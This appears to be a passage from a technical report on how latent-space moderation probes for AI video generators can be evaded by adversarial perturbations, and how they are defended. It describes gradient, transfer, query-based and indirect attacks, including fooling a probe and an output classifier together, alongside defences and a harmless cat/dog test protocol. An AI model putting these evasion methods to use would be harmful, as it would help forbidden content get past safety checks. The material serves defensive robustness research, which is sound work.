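Here $z$ is the latent, $y$ is the correct label "cat", $\delta_k$ is the perturbation after $k$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction in which each entry should move. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ then enforces an L-infinity limit of $\varepsilon$ by clipping each entry of the perturbation to $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$.

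For example, with a budget of 0.05 and a step size of 0.02, an entry whose gradient stays positive moves to 0.02, then 0.04, then 0.06, which the projection cuts back to 0.05. If the gradient turns negative after the second step, the entry returns from 0.04 to 0.02.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. For a linear probe, this is the best possible perturbation within an L-infinity budget, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In the earlier example, one step of 0.0094 in every entry lowers the score by 10.

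For a nonlinear probe, the gradient at the starting point can become misleading after a short distance, so several small steps usually work better than one large one. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* used 15 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.1 to disrupt image editing. Because the steps total 0.15, a pixel could reach the limit even if one or two of them went the wrong way.

A successful search proves that a misclassified latent exists within the budget, provided the decoded video still shows a cat. A failed search is much weaker evidence that none exists, particularly if the search took only one step.

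Researchers already use gradients of latent classifiers during generation, though for protection. *ASCG* (2026) trains a classifier on an image model's noisy latents and their step numbers, then follows its gradient to steer the latent away from harmful content. It changes only the regions that contribute most to the classifier's score. Such gradients can therefore be computed partway through denoising. But an evader who simply followed the gradient could also remove the harmful content they wanted to keep, and this is more likely the more reliably *ASCG* works as a safeguard.

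Minimum-distance methods look for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, with no budget set in advance:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{such that the probe labels } z+\delta \text{ as "dog"}$$

Minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, usually need gradients as well. A common approach treats the probe as linear to estimate the distance to its decision boundary, moves the latent there, and repeats until the label changes. This gives a perturbation length for each clip, so a tester can report, for instance, that half the clips flip at a length of 12 or less.

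The length of a successful perturbation found by search is an upper limit on the shortest length that works, because a shorter perturbation may exist. A certified radius gives a lower limit. If a search changes the moderator's decision on a clip with a perturbation of length 12, and the clip's certified radius is 3, the shortest successful perturbation has a length between 3 and 12.

Universal perturbations apply one fixed change to many inputs. The search maximises the average loss over a sample of $m$ latents:

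$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(z_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

An attacker needs gradients and a set of latents to find the perturbation, but not to use it. Someone could write software that adds the same pattern to every latent before uploading it. If the pattern also worked on latents not used in the search, that would suggest the probe has a consistent blind spot rather than isolated errors. But the company might fairly easily recognise a fixed pattern after seeing a few examples.

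### Methods that work without the private probe

An attacker who can't get the probe's gradients may train a substitute, attack that and hope the perturbation transfers to the probe. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that different models' decision boundaries lie close together and that adversarial examples fill a continuous region of about 25 dimensions. When these regions have more dimensions, those of two models are more likely to overlap, which makes transfer more likely. But the researchers also constructed cases where transfer fails, and they suggested that a model could be defended against transferred attacks even if direct ones still succeed.

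*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a perturbation transfers from one network to another depends on where it is added. Changes to an input that both networks share tend to transfer, while changes to a network's internal representation mostly don't.

Two networks can give identical outputs for every input but represent the input differently inside. Suppose the first computes an internal representation $\phi(x)$ and multiplies it by weights $w$. The second uses $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, so the matrices cancel in the product. Any change to $x$ affects both outputs equally, but adding the same $\delta$ to each internal representation shifts the first output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot Q\delta$.

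If $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the best perturbation for the attacked network, the shift in the other network's score divided by the shift in the attacked network's score is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. This cosine is as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ for a representation with $H$ entries, or 0.00075 for 1.12 million entries. A perturbation that lowered the attacked network's score by 10 would usually change the other network's score by less than 0.01, and would raise that score half the time.

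To test the idea, Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They searched for universal perturbations that would turn 20 images of one class into another, then applied them to networks not used in the search. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the new networks as on the original ones, or slightly worse. Perturbations of internal layers rarely transferred, apart from some success at the earliest layer. Using up to seven networks in the search made little difference. The smallest perturbation budget tested was 0.25, well above the usual 8/255 for images, so the experiment provides little evidence about faint perturbations.

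Two probes built for the same generator share its latent as an input, so perturbations would plausibly transfer between them. When generators have different autoencoders, their latents differ too, and each latent is an internal representation of its own generator. A perturbation made for one might not match the shape of another's latent array. Yang and colleagues had FlowGuard convert latents to pictures first because of these differences. Gupta and colleagues didn't test video latents, so applying their work here is an inference.

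A substitute would therefore be most useful if it used the same autoencoder as the private probe, and for open models such as CogVideoX that autoencoder is public. The substitute doesn't have to be a close copy of the private probe. Suppose both are linear, their weight vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3 between them, and a video has a margin of 10 on each. The shortest perturbation that flips the substitute has length 10 and lowers the private probe's score by only 3. Extending it to a length of about 33 would flip the private probe too, which is still only 3% of the latent's length.

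FlowGuard uses a separate linear decoder for each generator, so raw latent perturbations are unlikely to transfer between generators. But it uses the same image classifier for all of them, so a pattern that caused a misclassification on one generator might be reproduced on another.

A successful transferred attack shows that the two probes share at least some errors, but the private probe may be easy to fool directly even if the transfer fails.

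Query-based search uses the private probe's responses. If the service returns a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by repeatedly making small changes to the latent and checking whether the score falls. If it returns only "accepted" or "refused", the attacker can start from an accepted latent and move towards the refused one while staying on the accepted side of the boundary.

The time an attack takes depends heavily on which part of the system the attacker controls. Measuring the effect of every entry in the latent separately would take about 1.12 million queries. If each query required generating a full CogVideoX clip, which takes 113 seconds, the measurements would take four years on one graphics processor. If the service accepted latents from outside, the probe could score the same number in under two hours, at 5.4 milliseconds each. Practical searches need fewer queries because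 they change many entries at once. A fast probe saves the service time, but it also lets an attacker make more attempts in the same time unless the service limits queries.

The scores a service returns can reveal little about the effect of a small perturbation. In the earlier linear example, a random perturbation of length 10 changed the raw score by about 0.01. For a clip with a probability of 0.9999, a change of 0.01 in the gap between the raw scores would change the probability by only one millionth, and rounding to two decimal places would hide that change.

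In the remaining family of methods, the attacker changes the latent indirectly, through the prompt, the reference material, the starting noise or the generator's weights. Write the finished latent as $G(x,\epsilon)$, where $x$ is whatever the attacker controls and $\epsilon$ is the noise. The search then looks for an input whose latents receive a low violation score $s$ on average:

$$\min_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[s(G(x,\epsilon))\big]\quad\text{while the decoded video still shows a cat}$$

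The condition at the end replaces a norm budget. For images and noise arrays, the attacker can search using gradients that pass back through every denoising step, as Dou and colleagues did over 30 steps with an image model. A video model with 50 steps and a much larger latent would need far more memory and computation. Prompts are discrete, so the attacker has to try alternatives, which usually takes many queries.

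These indirect methods are generally harder than perturbing the latent directly. But a successful one would be the strongest evidence of risk for a hosted service, because it would use only the controls that customers have.

### Which methods fit which kind of access

The table separates what related experiments or existing services have shown from what remains an inference about latent probes.

| Who | Applicable methods | What has been shown | What is inferred |
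|---|---|---|---|
| User with a prompt only | Repetition, query-based search over wording, transferred prompts | Detectors caught most content from prompts reworded to pass other filters (Pang and colleagues, among others) | Prompts optimised against the probe itself would evade it more often |
| User with a reference image or video | Indirect change through the encoder, transfer | Pixel perturbations disrupt image editing (*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*) | A perturbed reference could lower a probe's score while the content stays |
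| User who chooses the seed | Trying many seeds | DDIM gives the same latent from the same start (Pang and colleagues) | The user could predict a hosted open model's latent and select seeds offline |
| User who supplies the starting noise | Indirect gradient search | Slight changes misled an image classifier (Dou and colleagues) | The same would work on a latent probe |
| User who loads an add-on model | Indirect change through the weights | Training a generator raised a latent quality score while the videos got worse (Su and colleagues) | An add-on could evade a probe and keep the video usable |
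| User whose device sends latents to a server | Transfer, query-based search, universal perturbations; all gradient methods if the probe leaks | A public service decodes latents from outside (Hugging Face) | Small perturbations would evade a probe placed before the decoder |
| User whose device finishes a latent from a server | None needed | *EC-Diff* leaves the later steps to the device | The user could change the content after the check |
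| Person running open weights | All, but removing the probe is easier | Users could disable Stable Diffusion's classifier (Kamachee and colleagues) | Perturbing the latent adds almost nothing to what this person can already do |
| Insider | All, depending on permissions | No case in the studies discussed here | Perturbation would be harder to notice than switching off the probe |

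## Making the probe itself more robust, and testing it

A company that checks latents from outside can change how it trains the probe, how it processes a latent before scoring it, or how many classifiers must agree. Nobody appears to have published a test of these defences on video latents. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where several defences looked strong until someone designed a better attack.

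### Training on perturbed latents

Adversarial training teaches a classifier on the worst perturbations that a search can find. It remains one of the most effective defences on standard benchmarks, according to Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. For a latent probe with parameters $\theta$, the goal would be

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell_\theta(z_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

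In the inner part, the trainer attacks the probe by running projected gradient ascent on each training latent $z_i$, within the budget $\varepsilon$. In the outer part, the trainer adjusts the probe's parameters to lower the loss on those perturbed latents. The trainer has to repeat the attack in every round because old perturbations stop working as the probe changes.

With ten search steps per latent, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. That would still be feasible for the larger CogVideoX probe. If a backward pass takes twice as long as the 5.4-millisecond forward pass, going through the 8,830 training clips once would take about 26 minutes on one GPU.

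Finding enough data would be harder. Adversarially trained classifiers often get worse on perturbed test images while their training loss is still falling, and the best remedy so far is to add a huge number of synthetic images. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, Huang and colleagues list a network trained without synthetic images that correctly classified 55.3% of test images perturbed within an L-infinity budget of 8/255. A similar network trained for longer, with 20 million synthetic images, reached 67.3%. If each CogVideoX clip takes 113 seconds to generate, one million clips would take 3.6 years on one processor. Encoding existing videos takes much less computation, but their latents may differ from those of generated videos.

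The same team also trained classifiers to match the internal features of a frozen diffusion model. On ImageNet, this raised one network's accuracy under attack from 54.3% to 56.4% and added about 13% to the training time. A video service already has such a model in its generator, but whether matching the generator's features would help a latent probe is an open question.

Randomly damaged training images are easier to produce than adversarial ones. *ASCG* trained its latent classifier on 6,000 images, some with intense colour noise in random patches. It did not search for the changes that the classifier handles worst, so this is not adversarial training.

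Adversarial training protects best against the kind of perturbation used in training. Some protection can carry over to another norm, though the method doesn't guarantee it. The best CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 study, trained against L-infinity perturbations, classified 73.7% of images correctly under L2 perturbations of length 0.5.

In latent space, if the perturbation budget is too large, the inner search can also remove the cat from a video that is still labeled "cat", and the probe will learn to flag videos without cats. The trainer should therefore decode a sample of perturbed latents before settling on a budget.

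### Randomised smoothing

A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a stronger one. Randomised smoothing offers a proof of robustness instead. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the defender classifies many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added, and uses the most common label as the decision.

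Suppose the probe gives a noisy copy the winning label with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half. No perturbation with an L2 norm below the certified radius $R$ can then change the winner:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 99%, it gives 2.326.

The proof uses the worst case among probes that give the same label to 99% of the noisy copies. A perturbation shifts all the copies together, so it changes the most labels if the other 1% all lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the shift. That boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the centre of the copies. More than half the copies keep the original label until the centre reaches the boundary.

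With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and 99% agreement, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. That is about 0.1% of the length of a CogVideoX latent, which is 1,060 in normalised units. The noise has a length of about 530, which is 456 times the certified radius. The warm tint in the earlier example was a mild change of colour with a length of 26.5, so this certificate would not cover it.

The company has to estimate $p$ from samples. To be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99, it would need 688 noisy copies that all receive the same label. The CogVideoX probe would take 3.7 seconds to score them one at a time. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per certificate, which would take the probe nine minutes. Even if all 100,000 received the same label, the radius would rise only to about 1.9.

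Increasing the noise enlarges the radius faster than taking more samples does. To cover a perturbation of length 10, as in the linear example, the company would need noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6, even if the probe classified all 100,000 noisy copies the same way. That is more than twice the standard deviation of the latent's own entries. According to the 2019 paper, large pictures stay recognisable under stronger noise than small ones. Video latents may too, because consecutive frames repeat much of the same content. The company would have to measure how much noise a video probe could tolerate.

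A vote without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and the probe would process a hundred in about half a second. But the method abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause an abstention with a perturbation slightly shorter than the radius, so a moderation service shouldn't treat abstentions as approvals.

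Smoothing also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, even when the classifier is trained on noisy ones. On ImageNet, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of unperturbed images correctly and had correct labels certified at that radius for 49%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. If the probe is linear, smoothing doesn't change its decisions and only certifies the existing distance to the decision boundary.

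A certified decision can still be wrong, because the certificate only guarantees that changes to the input within a certain radius won't alter the decision. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes an attack that searches for misclassified images with large certified radii. It makes smooth changes to an image that exceed the original's certified radius, so the proof still holds. A service that trusted every "not violating" decision with a large radius would be vulnerable to this attack.

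### Why the defender must draw the noise

The noise already in a partly denoised latent does not by itself give a probe the guarantee of randomized smoothing. The proof requires the defender to draw the noise after the attacker has chosen the perturbation. An attacker who has the noisy latent, or can reproduce it from the seed, can search for a perturbation that works with that exact noise.

The existing noise also does not meet the proof's other conditions. There is only one draw, so a vote across draws is impossible. After the first denoising step, the noise is also no longer independent of the picture, because the model has built the picture from it.

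After it receives the latent, the company therefore has to add new noise that users can't predict. If the service lets users choose a seed, it should use a separate random number generator for the probe, because software that sets one seed for the whole program could let the user control the probe's noise too.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, show that certified robustness depends heavily on that generator. When they altered one bit in every 64 inside a common generator, the certified robustness was wrong by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency. An ordinary user couldn't make this change, but an insider or the supplier of a compromised software library could.

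### Purification

Purification uses a diffusion model to clean an input before passing it to a classifier. The defender adds noise to the input to try to mask any perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. The company could add enough noise to a finished video latent to return it to the noise level of five steps earlier, then denoise it again. In CogVideoX, this would take about 10.6 seconds.

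Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification doesn't restore the original image from a perturbed one. On CIFAR-10, it increased the average distance to the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64. Most of the change came from the purifier's random noise, which affected the output about 170 times as much as small differences in the input did.

When they held the noise fixed, they found a real protective effect. A cluster of slightly different images shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24, so a perturbation reached the classifier at about a quarter of its original length. Stronger noise shrank the cluster further, and accuracy under attack rose from 0.1% with very little noise to 35.3% at the strongest setting they list. However, enough noise also destroys the content.

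Earlier tests had suggested far more protection because the attacker and the defender used different noise. With new noise each time, the purified classifier was right on 71.9% of CIFAR-10 images perturbed within 8/255. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many draws of the noise, $\xi_1$ to $\xi_m$:

$$g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\delta\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta,\,\xi_j),\,y\big)$$

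Here $f$ purifies the image $x$ and classifies the result. Averaging lowered the accuracy to 59.3%. When Liu and Wei gave the attack the same noise the defender would use, the accuracy fell to 23.7%.

Averaging the attack over draws of the noise helps only a little because each draw has its own best perturbation. The best perturbations for two draws had a correlation of 0.08. The averaged attack had a correlation of 0.17 with the best perturbation for the draw used in the test.

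The figure a company should rely on, 59.3% or 23.7%, depends on whether the attacker knows the noise. If the noise is secret and new each time, the attacker can't run the stronger attack. But 59.3% reflects only the best search tried under those conditions, and a better search could lower it. New noise also gives the attacker another chance with each attempt, as repeating a prompt does. A tester should report both figures.

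Liu and Wei studied models that denoise pixels and left latent and flow-matching models to future work. Their analysis suggests that purification mainly shrinks changes that make an image look unnatural and preserves those that natural images could contain. This limit would probably apply to latent and flow-matching models too, so an attacker could look for a perturbation that the denoiser treats as content. Stable Diffusion's denoiser seemed to treat perturbations this way in experiments by Xue and colleagues.

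### Defences that only hide the gradient

Purification is one of many defences that looked robust because they made misclassified inputs harder for an attacker to find, without removing them. Researchers call this gradient masking.

For example, suppose a company rounds every latent entry to the nearest 0.1 before scoring. Small changes usually don't affect the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient-based search makes no progress. The tester might then report perfect robustness. But raising an entry from 0.24 to 0.26 raises its rounded value from 0.2 to 0.3, a change five times as large. A better test keeps the rounding when it scores a latent but ignores it when it computes the gradient.

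Very confident probabilities can cause the same problem. If the computer rounds a probability of 0.99999999 to 1, the gradient of the loss becomes zero, which is another reason to work with the raw scores.

Inflated robustness is harder to detect when it comes from randomness, as a design close to a latent probe shows. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) added noise to a picture, passed it through a frozen diffusion model and trained a small classifier on the model's internal features. One version reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. When Huang and colleagues averaged the gradient over the random noise, accuracy fell to 17.3%.

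The original results already contained warnings. One linear classifier was right on 61% of images under a 20-step gradient search but only 4% under AutoAttack, so the gradient search was clearly too weak. Another version scored higher under AutoAttack (56%) than under one of the attacks that AutoAttack includes (44%). That shouldn't happen with a deterministic classifier and matching settings, because AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every included attack.

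Huang and colleagues also fixed the noise and tested a similar classifier. It withstood very small perturbations better than an ordinary network but wasn't competitive without adversarial training. A detector such as Wukong, which also uses a denoiser's features, might start with a similar small advantage.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

A diffusion model can also do the classifying itself. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, add known noise $\epsilon$ to an image and ask the model to predict it once for each possible label. The label that gives the smallest average error wins:

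$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\|\hat\epsilon(x_t,y)-\epsilon\|_2^2\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\|\hat\epsilon(x_t,y')-\epsilon\|_2^2\big)}$$

For a video, the labels could be "a garden with a cat" and "a garden with a dog". If the model predicts the noise better with the cat label than with the dog label, the latent probably represents a cat.

Before classifying, the method also adjusts the image to make it more likely under the diffusion model. It reached 75.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. The same team had used exact gradients to attack DiffPure, a well-known purifier, and lowered its accuracy from 71.29% to 44.53%, so they knew that weak attacks can overstate robustness. They also found very little random variation in their own classifier's gradients.

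*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) applies the idea to Stable Diffusion 2.0 and trains the model further on perturbed images. It reports 82.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, and 86.05% with an L2 budget of 0.05. The gap is suspiciously small, because on a 32 × 32 colour image the L-infinity budget allows perturbations up to about 55 times as large, measured in L2 norm. The L-infinity attack may have used its larger budget poorly.

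Computation time is the main obstacle for video. If each test took as long as a CogVideoX denoising step, testing two labels at 50 noise levels would take 211 seconds, nearly twice as long as generating the clip. If the generator is public, the attacker also has white-box access to the classifier.

### Filters, several steps and a second classifier

A low-pass filter like FlowGuard's removes fine detail with very little computation. For example, averaging each 2 × 2 block of latent positions erases a pattern that alternates between +0.05 and −0.05, but preserves a shift of +0.05 across the whole block. An attacker who knows about the filter can compute the gradient through it and find smooth patterns that still fool the probe.

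The filter may still stop attacks designed without knowledge of it. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier relied more on fine detail than those against an adversarially trained one. The difference was smaller on ImageNet, and none of the classifiers was a video probe.

Combining several denoising steps, as LVD does with its vote, means an attacker has to fool more than one detector, but the gain in robustness may be modest. Suppose LVD's 20 detectors were linear, with equal margins and orthogonal weight vectors, and the perturbation reached every step unchanged. At a threshold of 60%, an attacker would have to flip nine detectors, and the shortest perturbation that did so would be $\sqrt{9} = 3$ times as long as the shortest one that flipped a single detector. The gain would be smaller if the detectors had learned similar features.

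The company could also require the probe and an output classifier to agree before it releases a clip. A perturbation designed only for the probe would probably not fool a classifier that examines the frames, because the two networks have different inputs. An attacker who knew about both would search for a perturbation that brings both scores below their thresholds:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max\big\{s_{\text{probe}}(z+\delta)-\tau_{\text{probe}},\ \ s_{\text{out}}(D(z+\delta))-\tau_{\text{out}}\big\}$$

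The search succeeds when this value is zero or less. With a public decoder $D$ and copies of both classifiers, the attacker could compute all the gradients needed.

The agreement check keeps most of the probe's speed advantage. Clips that the probe flags still need no decoding, and the service has to decode the others anyway to deliver them. The check adds only the output classifier's running time, which is 3 to 5 seconds per clip for SafeWatch. It may also increase false alarms. If each classifier wrongly flags 1% of acceptable clips, together they could wrongly flag up to 2%.

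### What Google found with probes on Gemini

Google has deployed probes on a much larger scale, though for text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers that use the internal activations of Google's language model Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed probes that now run in the public product.

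The main difficulty was distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the probe encounters in use. A probe that averaged over all the words in a prompt missed 14% of short attack prompts. It missed 99% when the harmful request was hidden in a very long prompt, because averaging diluted the request among hundreds of thousands of harmless words. The team selected a probe that averages over short windows and takes the highest result. It missed 3% of the long attack prompts, even though it was trained only on short ones.

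The CogVideoX probe also averages over positions and frames, so the signal from a cat that appears for half a second in a long clip could be diluted in the same way. Its transformer might prevent this by passing information between frames before the final average. Taking a maximum instead is not always better, since one of the Gemini probes that did so flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues also paired a probe with a larger language model. The probe classifies a prompt alone when its score is very low or very high, and the larger model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to the larger model gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. A video service could pair a latent probe with SafeWatch. If 8% of clips went to SafeWatch, the average extra time would be less than half a second per clip.

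This arrangement helps more with naturally ambiguous clips than with attacks. If a perturbation pushes the probe's score below the lower threshold, the clip never reaches the larger model. In the linear example, if the lower threshold were 2 points further away, the attacker would need a perturbation of length 12 instead of 10.

Deliberate attacks remained a problem for Google too. When another model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The team concludes that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

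### How far the image results carry over

The table gives recent results for the two defences with the most comparable figures. All budgets are L-infinity, and the purification results with new noise use the averaged attack.

| Defence | Source | Images and budget | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.1% | 72.0% |
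| Adversarial training | Huang and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | 76.3% | 56.4% |
| Purification, new noise | Liu and Wei | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| Purification, fixed noise | Liu and Wei | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 85.8% | 23.7% |
| Purification, new noise | Liu and Wei | ImageNet, 4/255 | 67.2% | 59.0% |
| Purification, fixed noise | Liu and Wei | ImageNet, 4/255 | 68.5% | 29.5% |

These percentages can't be used to predict how a video probe will perform. A CogVideoX latent has 366 times as many entries as a CIFAR-10 image, and a perturbation budget set for pixels has no natural equivalent in a latent. A moderation probe has only two classes, so its task should be easier than an ImageNet classifier's, but it may have only a few thousand training clips.

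The broader lessons are more likely to carry over. An adversarially trained probe should withstand perturbations within its training budget better than an ordinary one. A defence that relies on randomness will probably look stronger than it is until someone tests it with the noise fixed. A company could check both predictions with little effort, since the probe is small and the latents are easy to store.

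### A test without prohibited material

Testers don't need illegal or explicit videos to find out whether a defence works. They can train a probe of the same design on a harmless category and attack that:

1. Generate pairs of clips with matching prompts, such as the same garden with a cat in one clip and a dog in the other. This keeps the probe from relying on differences in source or lighting. Put all clips from one prompt in the same part of the training and test split.
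2. Train the probe with the same architecture, method and amount of data as the deployed one, treating cats as the forbidden category.
3. Set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of unperturbed dog clips. Repeat this for every defence, so that none gains an advantage by flagging more of everything.
4. State the budgets in normalised latent units and in both norms. L2 lengths of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 would cover about 0.1% to 9% of the latent's length. Include random noise of the same lengths for comparison.
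5. Attack the complete defence with full knowledge of how it works, including any filter, purifier or second classifier. If it uses random noise, attack it once with the noise fixed and once with new noise.
6. Decode each successful perturbation and have people check whether the cat is still there, without telling them the probe's decision.
7. Report the true-positive rate for each budget, alongside the rate without perturbation.

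The fifth step is the adaptive evaluation, which takes the most work. The tester should use raw scores, try several starting points and keep the most successful result for each clip. Some simple checks can expose a weak search. More steps shouldn't make the attack less successful, and with an unlimited budget it should almost always flip the decision. If random noise works as well as the gradient search, something is probably wrong with the gradient.

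The third step needs enough acceptable clips to measure a low false-positive rate. With 1,000 dog clips and ten false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. Several thousand clips would give a more useful estimate.

Suppose the probe flags 950 of 1,000 unperturbed cat clips. With an L2 budget of 10, the search finds perturbations that make the probe miss 300 of them, but only 240 of those still show a cat. The true-positive rate under attack is (950 − 240)/1,000, or 71%. The tester should then repeat the search on the 60 clips that no longer show a cat, adding a penalty for changing the content, because a different perturbation might hide the cat from the probe without removing it from the video.

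Counting broken outputs as successes can also misdirect an automated search. When Google's team used such a search to improve its adversarial prompts, early runs produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring counted the missing responses as successes.

Testing with a stand-in category evaluates the design and the training method, but not the deployed probe. The company can learn something about the deployed probe by perturbing acceptable clips until the probe flags them. This measures how far those clips are from the decision boundary and needs no prohibited material. It doesn't measure how easily violating clips could evade the probe, because they may be closer to the boundary or further away, but very short distances would be a reason for concern.

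## Defences around the probe in deployed video services

A deployed probe would be one of several defences. A video service can also screen prompts and uploads, classify the decoded frames, send clips to human reviewers, suspend accounts and mark its videos as AI-generated. The damage from a successful perturbation depends on which of these the service uses and whether they fail on the same clips as the probe.

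### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes such a system. Text and image classifiers screened each request before the video model generated anything. Afterwards, classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's policies checked the frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the audio. OpenAI combined automated monitoring with human review to find patterns of misuse. It penalised users who broke the rules, notified them and let them respond. Every file carried C2PA metadata, a standard record of its origin, and downloaded videos also had a visible moving watermark.

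OpenAI restricted inputs too, limiting all video uploads and images of photorealistic people at launch. These limits also make a probe harder to attack, because a reference image or video gives a user finer control over the latent than a prompt does.

OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for developer access, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

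Google has published less about its safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash*, a model card from May 2026, covers a model that creates and edits video in the Gemini app and on YouTube. It lists "advanced production filters" and the SynthID watermark, but does not describe what the filters examine or how much they catch. Google's *Veo 2 Model Card*, which covers an older model, mentions filters on user inputs and generated outputs, and reports "low violation rates" without figures.

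None of these documents mentions a latent probe. Google's production filters could include one, since the company already runs probes on Gemini's text activations, but the model card does not indicate that they do.

OpenAI published detection rates for Sora 2's output checks. It ran thousands of adversarial prompts from red-teaming, in which testers try to obtain forbidden content, through a version of the model built to comply with any request. The last column is 100% minus the published share of acceptable content that passed.

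| Category | Unsafe content blocked | Acceptable content wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Adult sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Adult sexual content, with a likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

OpenAI doesn't describe the acceptable content in this test, so false alarms may differ in everyday traffic. It also doesn't describe any test with perturbed latents.

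### What remains when the probe is fooled

The layers differ in how much they help after a perturbation has got past the probe.

| Layer | What it still adds |
|---|---|
| Prompt check | Stops some requests before a latent exists |
| Upload check | Stops some reference pictures that show forbidden content |
| Output classifier | Scores the frames that people will see |
| Human review | Finds some violations after release, through reports and patterns of use |
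| Account penalties | Limit further attempts |
| Provenance marks | Help people trace a clip, but block nothing |

A prompt check can't help a service that decodes latents submitted from outside, because there may be no prompt. Direct perturbation is also most realistic in this kind of service. Even an honest prompt can produce a violation. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* gives the example of a request for "a video of a civil conflict" that returns extreme gore.

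The output classifier is then the main remaining defence. It should perform about as well as usual if the perturbation barely changes the video and the attacker designed the perturbation only to evade the probe.

Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 violating latents and 800 of them fool the probe. An output classifier that catches 95% of violating clips would normally stop about 760 of those 800, leaving 40. If all 1,000 fooled the probe, about 50 would get through, the same number as with the output classifier alone. This limit no longer holds if the attacker can search for a perturbation that fools both models.

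The limit also depends on running the output classifier on every clip that the probe accepts. Using the fast probe to decide which clips get the slower check could save money, but any clip that evaded the probe would also skip the classifier. The saving would be small for CogVideoX, because SafeWatch takes 3 to 5 seconds per clip, about 3% to 4% of the 113 seconds needed to generate one, although the two timings come from different hardware. A service that only decodes latents would save a larger share of its processing time, because decoding takes at most about 7 seconds.

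### Whether the layers fail together

Two classifiers that each miss 5% of violating clips will together miss 0.25% if their errors are independent. If they miss exactly the same clips, they will together miss 5%, and the additional classifier adds nothing. For miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, the general formula is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. In this example, a correlation of only 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 0.25% to about 1.7%, nearly seven times as high.

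OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) contains enough data to measure this correlation for still images. OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, used an automated grader to identify the violating ones, and recorded which of those its prompt check and its image check would each have caught. It tested the standard mode and a thinking mode, in which the model reasons about the request first. The final row gives the product of the two checks' miss rates.

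| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
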